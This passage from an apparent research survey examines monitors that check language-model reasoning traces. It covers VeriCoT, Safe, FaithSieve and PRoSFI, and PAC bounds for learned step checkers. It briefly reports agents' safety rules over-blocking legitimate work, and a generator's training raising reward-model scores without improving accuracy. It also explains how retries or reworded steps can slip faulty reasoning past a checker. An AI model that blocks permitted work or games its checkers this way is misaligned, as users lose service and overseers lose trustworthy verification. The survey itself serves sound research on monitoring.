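The rules made agents safer but also blocked legitimate work, even though the prompts included an explicit warning against blocking genuine requests. Bhat and colleagues attribute this over-blocking to vague policies. Proving that the code matches its specification doesn't help, because a vague policy leaves open what the specification should be.

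They also acknowledge that an incomplete policy lets violations through, since no checker tests a rule that nobody wrote down.

Inspecting traces finds some missing rules, but ten tasks are a small sample. A rule that matters in 5% of tasks has about a 60% chance of not coming up in any of the ten. Someone must also notice that a run went wrong. This is fairly easy on τ²-bench, because the benchmark stores the correct final state for each task. A real shop has no such record, so it would have to find its missing rules from complaints or by having staff read traces.

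## VeriCoT and Safe, which translate each step into logic

interwhen's checkers compare values in a trace with a rule. A monitor that could also test whether each sentence follows from the ones before it would cover the whole argument, because valid steps add up. Suppose every step follows logically from a fixed set of premises and the earlier steps, and all the premises are true. The first step is then true because it follows from true premises. If all steps before step k are true, step k follows from true statements and is true as well. By induction, every step is true, including the conclusion.

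A monitor can apply this argument to a partial trace, and without a stored answer, because checking a step requires only the premises and the steps before it. But a single invalid step or false premise removes the guarantee from every later step that relies on it.

"Follows logically" has an exact meaning only for formulas, and language models mostly reason in ordinary language. VeriCoT and Safe therefore have a language model translate each step before a program checks it. VeriCoT translates steps into first-order logic and checks them with the solver Z3, while Safe translates them into Lean.

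### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, designed their method for subjects such as law and medicine, where much of an argument rests on a source document. VeriCoT keeps a store of established statements, which is empty at first, and processes each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula F. It reuses the names from earlier steps and declares new ones where it needs them. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
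2. Z3 tests whether F contradicts the store. If it does, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether F follows from the store, by searching for a case in which every stored statement is true and F is false. If no such case exists, F follows and joins the store.
4. If F neither follows nor contradicts the store, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge, and translates them too. VeriCoT keeps those that are consistent with the store and repeats the test. If F still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded.

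An optional check uses a language model to judge the premises. The model compares premises from the document with the document's text, and judges whether premises from common knowledge are acceptable in context.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The question includes his birth year and the fact that he lives with his parent Bob. According to the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

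| Step in the trace | Formula | Premise added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula, from the question |
| 2. He is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common knowledge |
| 3. Anyone aged 18 or less who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x: age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | the same rule with age(x, 2023) < 21, from the document |
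| 4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

Before step 2, the store contains a birth year but no statement about ages, so Z3 can assign Charlie any age. The added premise limits his age to at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 follows from the document's rule because anyone 18 or younger is under 21. Step 4 then follows from the statements already in the store.

With the formulas in the table, VeriCoT would not have reported a contradiction if step 2 had said "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues write that it would. An age of 14 satisfies both the premise and the wrong claim, so the two are consistent. Z3 would find that the claim doesn't follow, since Charlie could be 17, and VeriCoT would report it as ungrounded unless the search turned up another premise. To get a contradiction, the store would also need to contain a lower limit on his age.

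A trace is valid only if none of its steps has an error. The published algorithm still adds ungrounded steps to the store, so a later step can pass because it follows from an unsupported one. A pass on an individual step therefore doesn't show that the step is supported.

The store must not contain contradictions, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. If the store contained both "Charlie lives with Bob" and its negation, every later step would pass. Language models also handle contradictions badly, but in a different way. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) gave GPT-4o contradictory premises, where the correct response was to stop deducing. It stopped on only 56.0% of the questions. Often it noted the conflict and kept deducing.

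### Three steps that failed

In one trace about animals, the generator wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The second claim is false because the source text also says that the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT reported the step as ungrounded rather than contradictory. The solver couldn't detect the contradiction because no step had required the sentence about the rabbit, so VeriCoT had not added it to the store. A step can therefore contradict the document even when VeriCoT reports no contradiction.

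In another trace, the model concluded that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver large polymer drugs because they let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). VeriCoT reported a contradiction, but the error report itself depends on a premise VeriCoT had added from common knowledge, that such polymers weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

On a tax question, the model's reasoning included the statement that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT marked this step as untranslatable because its logic can't express possibility. The conclusion didn't depend on the statement. When the model received the error report, it deleted the sentence, and the trace passed.

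### Premises that the monitor supplies

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on ProofWriter (small sets of invented facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law). Without the premise search, VeriCoT passed 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the traces respectively, so almost every argument left something unstated. The full version passed many more. The figures for rejected traces are calculated from the others.

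| Test set | Traces | Passed | Correct answers, all traces | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ, a pass adds little evidence, and the difference could be chance because only about 86 traces passed. The same is true of SARA, with about 56 passes. ProofWriter's texts state their rules in short, regular sentences that translate easily into logic, while a research abstract leaves much more for the translator and the premise search to work out.

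On all three test sets, users who discard the traces VeriCoT rejects would lose mostly correct answers. The rejections could still be right, because these results measure only whether the final answer is correct, and a trace can reach the right answer through a bad step.

The premise search makes the method usable but is the weakest point of the guarantee, because it looks for whatever would make the step valid. The logic doesn't prevent it from restating the step as a premise, as it did with Charlie's birth year, although there the question confirmed the premise. Suppose the shop agent argues that a customer may return a worn coat because she has ordered ten times before. The search could supply the premise "regular customers may return worn goods", and the step would follow. The premise contradicts nothing already stored, so only the language-model judge can reject it.

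The judge found 83.9% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable on SARA, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 93.0% on BioASQ. If an argument needs three such premises and the SARA rate applies to each independently, there is a 59% chance that all three are acceptable. The judge can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT can prove that the translated argument follows from the inferred premises, but cannot guarantee that the original text or the premises are correct.

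VeriCoT also lists its premises in plain language, so a person can review them. Looking up a premise such as "children under 21 qualify" is much easier than judging whether a page of reasoning is sound.

When the generator received the error reports and revised its reasoning, the share of traces that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. The share of correct answers hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. Most of the revisions therefore made an argument easier to verify without changing its answer. This helps readers follow the argument, but a higher pass rate after feedback doesn't mean the model reasons better.

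### Safe

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions to mathematical problems. A generator writes five solutions to each problem, and Safe chooses one of them. A language model splits each solution into steps. For each step, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem whose proof would show that the step is correct. If Lean rejects the theorem's syntax, GPT-4o gets up to three attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt.

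One problem gives a shirt's sale price as $14.40, which is 60% off the original price. The generator concludes that the original price was $36. Without Lean's notation, the theorem for this step is:

If sale = 14.40 and sale = 0.4 × original, then original = 36.

The prover found a proof by simple algebra. Lean can also express claims that a calculator can't check, such as that an expression is zero if and only if x = −4.

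Each step ends in one of four states:

- no check needed, because the step only repeats or introduces something;
- translation failed;
- translated and proved;
- translated but not proved.

A small neural network then turns the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on solutions to problems with known answers. The network takes only the states as input, not the text, so two solutions with the same sequence of states get the same score. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model, which estimates from the text whether the solution will reach the right answer. It multiplies the weighted scores, so a very low value for either pulls the result down.

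The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of high-school competition problems, for three generators.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.1% | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| Most frequent of five answers | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.9% |
| Score from the four states | 55.1% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| Process reward model | 58.1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Two trained reward models combined | 59.6% | 50.1% | 79.8% |
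| Safe | 60.0% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| Perfect choice among the five | 70.8% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

The four states contain useful information, since a network given only these states chooses better than a majority vote for two of the three generators. But the gain over two combined reward models is small, except for DeepSeek-Math, and Safe needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

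Lean guarantees each proved theorem, but not the answer Safe chooses. The composition argument requires a proof for every step that makes a claim, but Safe may choose a solution with unproved steps if that solution has the highest overall score. Liu and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because rejecting every such solution would discard many correct ones.

### An unproved step is not a disproved step

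If the prover finds no proof within 16 attempts, the step may be wrong, GPT-4o may have translated a correct step into a false theorem, or the theorem may be true but the prover failed to prove it. To disprove the theorem, the prover must prove its negation.

Liu and colleagues ran Safe on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 problems. Safe produced valid Lean theorems for 72.2% of the steps and proved 81.2% of those theorems, leaving 5,792 unproved. A failed proof did not reliably indicate a mistake, since 40.4% of the steps with unproved theorems belonged to solutions with correct answers, compared with 56.7% of the proved steps.

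Similarly, VeriCoT's "ungrounded" verdict means only that the search found no sufficient premises, and a better search might find some. "Contradiction" is a stronger verdict, because the solver has shown that the step and the store can't both be true, though the mistake may lie in a premise or a translation rather than in the step itself.

A monitor that blocks every unproved step would therefore reject many correct ones. A safer monitor would treat "unproved" like the verdict "unknown" for the shop's payment rule, and ask for a simpler step or another check when a mistake would be serious.

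### How a valid proof can certify the wrong claim

Lean and Z3 check formulas, and a formula can be provable even though the sentence it translates is false. In Charlie's example, step 4 is that he qualifies in 2023, but its formula, Qualifies(charlie), contains no year. If the conclusion had been that he qualifies in 2030, when he will be 24 or 25, and the translation had again left out the year, Z3 would have accepted the conclusion.

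The shirt example shows the danger of assuming a premise. The theorem's assumption that the sale price is 0.4 times the original comes from the translator's reading of "60% off". Suppose the generator had misread this as "60% of the original price" and concluded that the shirt originally cost $24. A translator that followed the generator's reasoning would write sale = 0.6 × original, and Lean would accept a proof that the original price was $24, because the mistake would be in an assumption, which Lean doesn't check.

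A prover can also prove a claim without following the text's reasoning. Take the step "All primes are odd, so 97 is odd." The reason is false, because 2 is prime, but if a translator turns only the conclusion into a theorem, that theorem is easy to prove. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a locality mismatch. If a text derives b from a and then c from b, a proof that a implies c doesn't establish either step.

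Translation errors can make a theorem harder or easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) attains its maximum. If the translation drops the word "nonempty", the theorem is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur, and the prover fails on a correct step. If the translation instead swaps the order of the quantifiers, the theorem may become only the claim that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

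A translation that strengthens the claim tends to cause false rejections, while one that weakens it, for example by adding an assumption or dropping a condition from the conclusion, tends to cause false acceptances. Only false acceptances damage the guarantee, and they are harder to notice because the user sees a valid proof.

### How accurate the translations are

GPT-4o mini judged how well Safe's 30,809 valid theorems matched their steps. It rated 80.9% as good, 0.4% as fair and 18.6% as poor. If poorly matched theorems are as easy to prove as the others, nearly one in five of Safe's proofs is of a theorem that doesn't express its step. At that rate, the chance that five theorems in a row match well is about 35%.

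*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. It counted a translation as correct if the Lean code compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its match to the original at least 9 out of 10. Human reviewers confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations, so this test rarely accepts a bad translation, although it rejects some good ones.

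An agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read error messages produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed the test for meaning. People reviewed every rejection among the other 29.5% and confirmed translation errors in 23.8% of all statements. Most of the agent's gain in compiling code came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain was code that failed the test for meaning. An agent that keeps repairing code until Lean accepts it may end up with a different theorem from the one it was given.

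Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted only 21% of its own, which it made in a single attempt without tools. Two language models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations from the newer models that had compiled, and found real errors in only four. These results suggest that Safe's figures, which come from GPT-4o, are too pessimistic for a monitor built today. But textbook statements are complete and carefully worded, whereas a step in a trace often depends on definitions and assumptions several paragraphs earlier.

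Some sentences have no single correct translation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instructs labellers to mark a translation "not decidable" when reasonable readings of the source lead to different judgments. If the shop accepts returns "within 30 days", for example, a translator has to choose whether to count from the day of purchase or the day of delivery. Even a better model would have to get clarification from the shop.

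### Checking the translation before trusting the proof

Wang and colleagues designed FaithSieve to find the first error in a written proof, and it uses a Lean result only after checking the translation. It first breaks the proof into small transitions, each with the current goal and a list of the assumptions available at that point. The list matters in proofs by cases. If a proof treats odd and even m separately, "m is odd" is available in only one branch. VeriCoT has a single store without branches, so its translator would have to write every step in that branch as "if m is odd, then ...".

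A language model next compares the assumptions and conclusion of each Lean statement with the original. FaithSieve combines the results as

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol,

where S_prem scores the match of the assumptions, S_conc the match of the conclusion and S_hol the overall match, including the direction of the implication. Suppose the translation has lost one of two assumptions (S_prem = 0.5), keeps the conclusion exactly (S_conc = 1) and gets 0.8 overall. The score is then about 0.57. If the score is too low, a language model revises the statement using a report of what went wrong.

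The verdict on each transition is passed, refuted or inconclusive, so a failed proof doesn't automatically count as an error. On 350 olympiad problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81.43% of the proofs, compared with 72.29% for GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, FaithSieve scored 84.5% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 75.0%.

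FaithSieve substantially improves the accuracy of judging proofs, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct when it finds no error. The composition argument doesn't apply because FaithSieve, to save computing time, checks only a few transitions in detail, around the earliest one that a language model finds suspicious. The translation score also comes from a language model.

### Steps that the generator writes in formal language

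The translation problem would disappear if the generator wrote its reasoning in Lean. A Lean proof is a series of tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that every tactic Lean accepts is a valid step, even if later tactics fail or some goals are still open. Lean thus enforces the safety part of a proof tactic by tactic, but the liveness part, that the proof eventually closes every goal, can't be confirmed until the proof is complete.

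This is difficult for small models. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. In one version, the model had to write a complete Lean proof after its reasoning, and it earned the full reward if the answer was right and the proof passed. It met both conditions on only 13.77% of the hard test puzzles and 4.35% of a harder extra set. The proofs that passed were usually a single command that made Lean search for a proof automatically, so they had little to do with the written reasoning.

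In PRoSFI, a less demanding alternative, the model fills in a short form for each step with an identifier, the premises and earlier steps it uses, the logical rule, and the conclusion as a formula. A step may use at most four premises or earlier steps. A program turns each form into a small theorem, which an automatic prover tries to prove. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step doesn't pass, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

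Chen and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers. They used a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge whether the written reasoning was valid.

| Training | Correct answer, hard | Correct answer and valid reasoning, hard | Correct answer, extra | Correct answer and valid reasoning, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
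| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

The first row shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning. After ordinary training, the model got nine in ten hard puzzles right, but only about two in ten with a valid argument. Chen and colleagues write that complete Lean proofs made both answers and reasoning worse than ordinary training did. Their table supports that only for the extra set. On the hard set, correct answers rose slightly, and correct answers with valid reasoning rose by 11 points.

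When every PRoSFI step passes, the composition argument applies fully to the forms. The last form must contain the statement in question, so the chain of formulas proves the answer from the formal premises. This works partly because ProverQA supplies the premises in formal language. SARA's tax questions would require translating a document first, which would bring back the difficulties that VeriCoT faces.

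The proof doesn't cover the prose around the forms. Chen and colleagues point out that the formulas may leave out part of the reasoning, so a person reading the prose could still find a mistake in a trace whose forms all passed. Having people check the reasoning would take too long, so they used a language model to estimate how often it is valid.

### Modules in plain language

Research mathematics often uses concepts that Lean's library doesn't contain yet, and translating a paper into Lean can take experts months or years. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a formal proof but drops the formal language. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a short argument in plain language. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, but the dependencies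 can't be circular. A language model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it depends on are correct.

The composition argument has the same form as before, with modules in place of steps. If every module is valid and the starting premises are true, the final conclusion is true. But no program establishes that a module is valid, so the argument is only as reliable as the language model's verdicts. Barkallah and colleagues say that they give up the guarantee of correctness so that the method works for more kinds of mathematics. They prove instead that, for proofs that divide into short modules, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This is useful because language models tend to make more mistakes on long inputs.

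One error they found shows why separate modules help. In a solution to an olympiad problem, an earlier result states that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma misreads this as saying that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof, the two passages may be pages apart, but the module for the lemma puts the exact wording of the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it.

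Barkallah and colleagues tested the modular method on three collections of proofs with known errors and compared it with a language model that reads the whole proof. With eight runs on 200 competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the modular method found more of the errors, but both methods missed roughly 40% after eight runs. The hardest collection contains 16 attempts at research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of these errors and the whole-proof method found 54%, a difference of about three errors.

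The rewriting can also go wrong, for instance if the model silently repairs a gap in the original proof while turning it into modules. To reduce this risk, Barkallah and colleagues can have a language model compare the two versions and correct the differences. They suggest that generators could learn to write proofs as modules from the start, which would make the rewriting unnecessary.

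## Learning a step checker from labelled examples

In many subjects, no program can decide whether a step is valid, so the checker has to be a trained model. It can be trained on traces in which people have marked the first mistake. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many such traces a learner needs for a mathematical bound on the checker's errors to hold.

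A checker, or verifier, is a function h that takes a problem and a partial trace. It returns YES if the last step is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps, and NO otherwise. If an earlier step is wrong, h may return anything. To check a whole trace, the monitor runs h on each prefix in turn, and the first NO marks the first faulty step.

Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, and the agent writes:

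1. The customer bought the coat on 2 May.
2. Today is 5 June, so 34 days have passed.
3. The limit is 30 days, so the return is still in time.

A correct checker returns YES, YES and NO. It doesn't need to test whether the trace is getting anywhere.

The learner picks its checker from a fixed set H, called the verifier class. H could be twenty language models with different prompts, or all settings of a neural network's parameters. Most of the theorems assume that H contains a checker, h\*, whose verdicts are always right, but the learner isn't given h\* in advance.

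### Probably approximately correct

The framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives examples drawn independently from a fixed but unknown source D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a checker that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from D. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample.

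In the simplest version, SVPAC (simply-verifiably PAC), each example is a trace labelled with its first faulty step, or labelled as having none. The checker is right about a correct trace only if it passes every step, and about a faulty trace only if it passes every step before the first faulty one and rejects that one.

For a finite class H, the learner can return any checker that makes no error on the sample. It needs at most

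m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

traces, where |H| is the number of checkers in H. The proof is short:

1. Call a checker bad if it errs on more than a share ε of the traces from D. The probability that a particular bad checker gets all m training traces right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad checkers, so the probability that any of them gets the whole sample right is at most |H|e^(−εm).
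3. With the stated m, this probability is at most δ. The learner can always find a checker without errors on the sample, because h\* is one.

With about a million checkers (2²⁰) and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,850 traces.

| Checkers in H | ε | δ | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 760 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,850 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3,230 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2,310 |
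| 2²⁰ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 18,470 |

A larger class or greater confidence requires few extra traces, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with either. Reducing errors to a tenth requires ten times as many traces.

The bound also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. If only 5% of the traces from D are faulty, a checker with a 1% error rate could miss one faulty trace in five.

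For a large neural network, the formula gives a number too large to be useful. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the formula requires more than a trillion labelled traces. Choosing among twenty existing language models requires only 760 traces, provided that one of the models is perfect.

A developer can also test a finished checker on fresh traces. This is the case |H| = 1, because the checker was chosen without using those traces. If it makes no error on 461 of them, the developer can be 99% confident that its error rate on D is below 1%. This test works for a network of any size and doesn't require H to contain a perfect checker.

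### VC dimension and the length of the trace

If H is infinite, ln|H| is infinite too, but learning may still be possible. Suppose an agent has a budget for goodwill payments and spends some of it at each step. A step is valid if the remaining amount lies between two limits that the learner doesn't know. Each pair of limits gives a different checker, so H is infinite. Balcan and colleagues use a toy class of this form.

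But these checkers can't produce every pattern of verdicts. They can give any of the four combinations of YES and NO for remaining amounts of 20 and 50 euros, depending on their limits. For 20, 50 and 80 euros, no pair of limits passes 20 and 80 but rejects 50. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of checkers is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every combination of verdicts, which is 2 here.

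For ordinary yes-or-no classification with VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor, as Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, recall. A step checker has to be right at every step of a trace, which adds a factor for the maximum length T. Balcan and colleagues give the bound

O((1/ε)(d log T + log(1/δ))),

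where O(...) means "up to a constant factor". The length enters through a count of possible behaviours. A sample of m traces contains at most mT prefixes, and a checker's verdicts on them determine which traces it gets wrong. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, the checkers in H can produce at most (emT/d)ᵈ different patterns of verdicts on these prefixes, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of this number grows only with log T, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 triples that factor instead of multiplying it by 100.

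The proof adapts one by Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, who asked how many traces it takes to learn a generator. Their bound multiplies the VC-dimension term by log(1/ε). The bound for checkers omits this factor, although both proofs cover learners that return any candidate with no errors on the sample. The factor is about 4.6 at ε = 0.01, so it would be prudent to include it when planning how many traces to label.

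Hanneke and colleagues proved that the dependence on length can disappear for generators learned from complete traces. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, get the same result with a simpler method, a majority vote among generators trained on random resamples of the data. They also cite a proof that a single generator fitted to the data can't always avoid the factor log T. Both papers concern generators, so they don't settle the question for checkers, but the answer matters little in practice because it affects only a logarithmic factor.

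### What happens when the generator tries again

The SVPAC guarantee covers traces from D. When a monitor rejects a step, it usually has the generator try again, and the guarantee no longer holds after the retry.

As with Self-Proving models, each retry is another chance for a wrong attempt to pass. If every attempt at a hard problem is faulty and each has an independent 2% chance of passing the checker, the probability that at least one of 50 passes is about 64%.

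The new attempts also no longer come from D. Suppose every faulty trace in the shop's training data counts the 30 days from delivery instead of purchase, and no correct trace mentions delivery. A checker that rejects any step containing the word "delivery" makes no errors on D. After a rejection, the generator might write "the parcel arrived on 10 May, so only 26 days have passed." The checker passes this step even though it repeats the mistake. As Balcan and colleagues point out, the checker's own feedback may cause the change in distribution.

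More labelled traces from D wouldn't help in this example, because the checker's error rate on D is already zero. The soundness bound of Amit and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because it holds for every possible prover.

Training a generator on a checker's scores can widen the gap between those scores and the correctness of the generator's answers. *VeriGate* (2026) reports an experiment in which a process reward model's scores rose rapidly during such training, while final-answer accuracy stayed nearly flat.

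### A guarantee for every trace on most problems

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, TVPAC (trustably-verifiably PAC). Only the problems have to come from a fixed source, and the traces can be anything. For all but a share ε of the problems, the checker must accept every correct solution and reject every faulty trace. Where the checker meets this requirement, the generator can retry any number of times without getting a faulty trace accepted. On the remaining problems, repeated attempts may get one accepted.

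This requires richer training data. For each training problem, a "gold standard" reasoner supplies all the correct solutions. Each problem must have at most k correct solutions, where k is small, and the set of possible steps must be finite.

The learner arranges the correct solutions to a problem as a tree that branches wherever they differ. It labels every step in the tree as correct and every one-step departure from the tree as faulty. These examples cover all faulty traces, because every faulty trace leaves the tree somewhere, and a checker that rejects the departure rejects the trace. If a problem has one correct solution of ten steps and fifty possible steps at each point, a checker that rejects the 490 departures rejects all of the nearly 10¹⁷ faulty traces.

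The earlier proof then works with problems in place of traces. A bad checker is now one that errs on more than a fraction ε of problems, and for each of those problems it gets at least one of the examples built from it wrong. The formula for a finite class doesn't change, so with a million checkers and ε = δ = 0.01, we need about 1,850 problems, each with all its correct solutions. For a class with VC dimension d, the factor log T becomes log(kT|Σ|), where |Σ| is the number of possible steps.

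If a step in ordinary language has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible steps, |Σ|, is 10¹⁰⁰. The natural logarithm of |Σ| is only about 230, so the theorem's limit on the number of training problems stays manageable. But the theorem doesn't limit computation time, and no computer can go through all the departures one by one.

"Correct" also has a narrower meaning here than it did for SVPAC. The checker rejects any step that isn't part of a gold-standard solution, even if the step is logically valid. This steers the generator away from dead ends, but it also blocks good solutions that the gold standard lacks.

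If each problem has one correct solution, a program can use a checker this strict to find it. The program tries possible first steps until the checker accepts one, then does the same for the second step, and so on. With fifty possible steps at each of ten positions, this takes at most 500 checks. So when there are few possible steps, learning such a checker is as hard as learning to solve the problems.

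Balcan and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which the checker may pass wrong steps as long as it rejects every complete faulty solution. They illustrate the difference with logic puzzles that have exactly one solution, an assignment of "true" or "false" to each variable. Once every variable has a value, a checker can quickly test whether all the conditions hold. If a checker also rejected the first wrong value, the generator could switch that value and continue until it had the solution. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm solves all such puzzles, so no fast checker can flag the first wrong value in all of them. A monitor on a partial trace can therefore need far more computation to warn early about steps that can't lead to a solution than to check the solution at the end.

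### Problems with many correct solutions

A customer complaint may have thousands of acceptable replies, too many to list. Balcan and colleagues define γ-TVPAC for such problems. The learner sees one random correct solution for each training problem and no faulty solutions. For all but a fraction ε of problems, the checker must accept at least a fraction γ of the correct solutions and reject every faulty one.

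The learner keeps every checker in H that accepts all the training solutions. It then accepts a new trace only if all the remaining checkers accept it. The perfect checker h\* is always among them, so the combined checker never accepts a faulty trace, however small the sample. With few examples, however, the remaining checkers disagree on many traces, and the combined checker rejects most correct solutions too.

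Write η = 1 − γ for the share of correct solutions that the checker may reject. The proof shows that

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε)

training solutions are enough. The number of checkers now appears without a logarithm. The combined checker depends on which members of H remain, and there are 2^|H| possible sets of them, so the proof has to rule out bad sets instead of bad checkers. For a million checkers, ε = δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 727 million solutions.

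No learner can avoid this growth for every class. Suppose the shop has 100 equally common kinds of goodwill offer, one of which is forbidden. H contains 100 checkers, each of which rejects exactly one kind. The learner sees 25 permitted offers, so at least 75 kinds remain unseen, and each of them is equally likely to be the forbidden one. To accept half of the permitted offers, the learner's checker must accept some offers of at least 25 unseen kinds. The forbidden kind is among them with probability at least 25/75, or one third.

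The same argument works for a class of any size, as long as there are enough possible traces to divide up. With |H|/4 examples, any learner that accepts half of the correct solutions has at least a one-in-three chance of also accepting faulty ones. So the number of examples must grow in proportion to |H|.

In this example, one labelled faulty offer would have identified the forbidden kind immediately. The difficulty comes from combining a ban on false acceptances with training on correct solutions only. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) relax the ban by allowing a few false acceptances during learning, and they bound the total number of mistakes.

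### Classes closed under intersection

Some classes avoid the linear growth. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two of its checkers, it also contains the checker that accepts exactly what both accept.

Suppose there are 20 possible grounds for a refund and the shop recognises some of them. H contains one checker for each subset of grounds, or 2²⁰ in total. If one checker accepts damage and lateness and another accepts damage and wrong size, the checker that accepts only damage is also in H. The learner can therefore accept only the grounds it has seen in correct solutions. It never approves an unrecognised ground, but it rejects a rare valid one until it sees an example.

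In such a class, the combined checker is itself a member of H, so the proof only has to rule out bad members. The formula becomes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(ηε). With the same values as before, it gives about 18,500 solutions instead of 727 million, although both classes contain a million checkers. For an infinite intersection-closed class, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the trace.

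A learner can't get this saving by adding the missing intersections to an arbitrary class. In the example with the forbidden offer, H would then need a checker for every set of rejected kinds, or about 2¹⁰⁰ checkers, and the logarithm of that number is again proportional to 100.

The refund class is realistic for rules that list what is allowed, such as a fixed set of permitted tool calls. It is less realistic for mathematical reasoning in free text, where nobody has shown that a useful class of checkers has this property.

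### Wrong labels, imperfect classes and new problems

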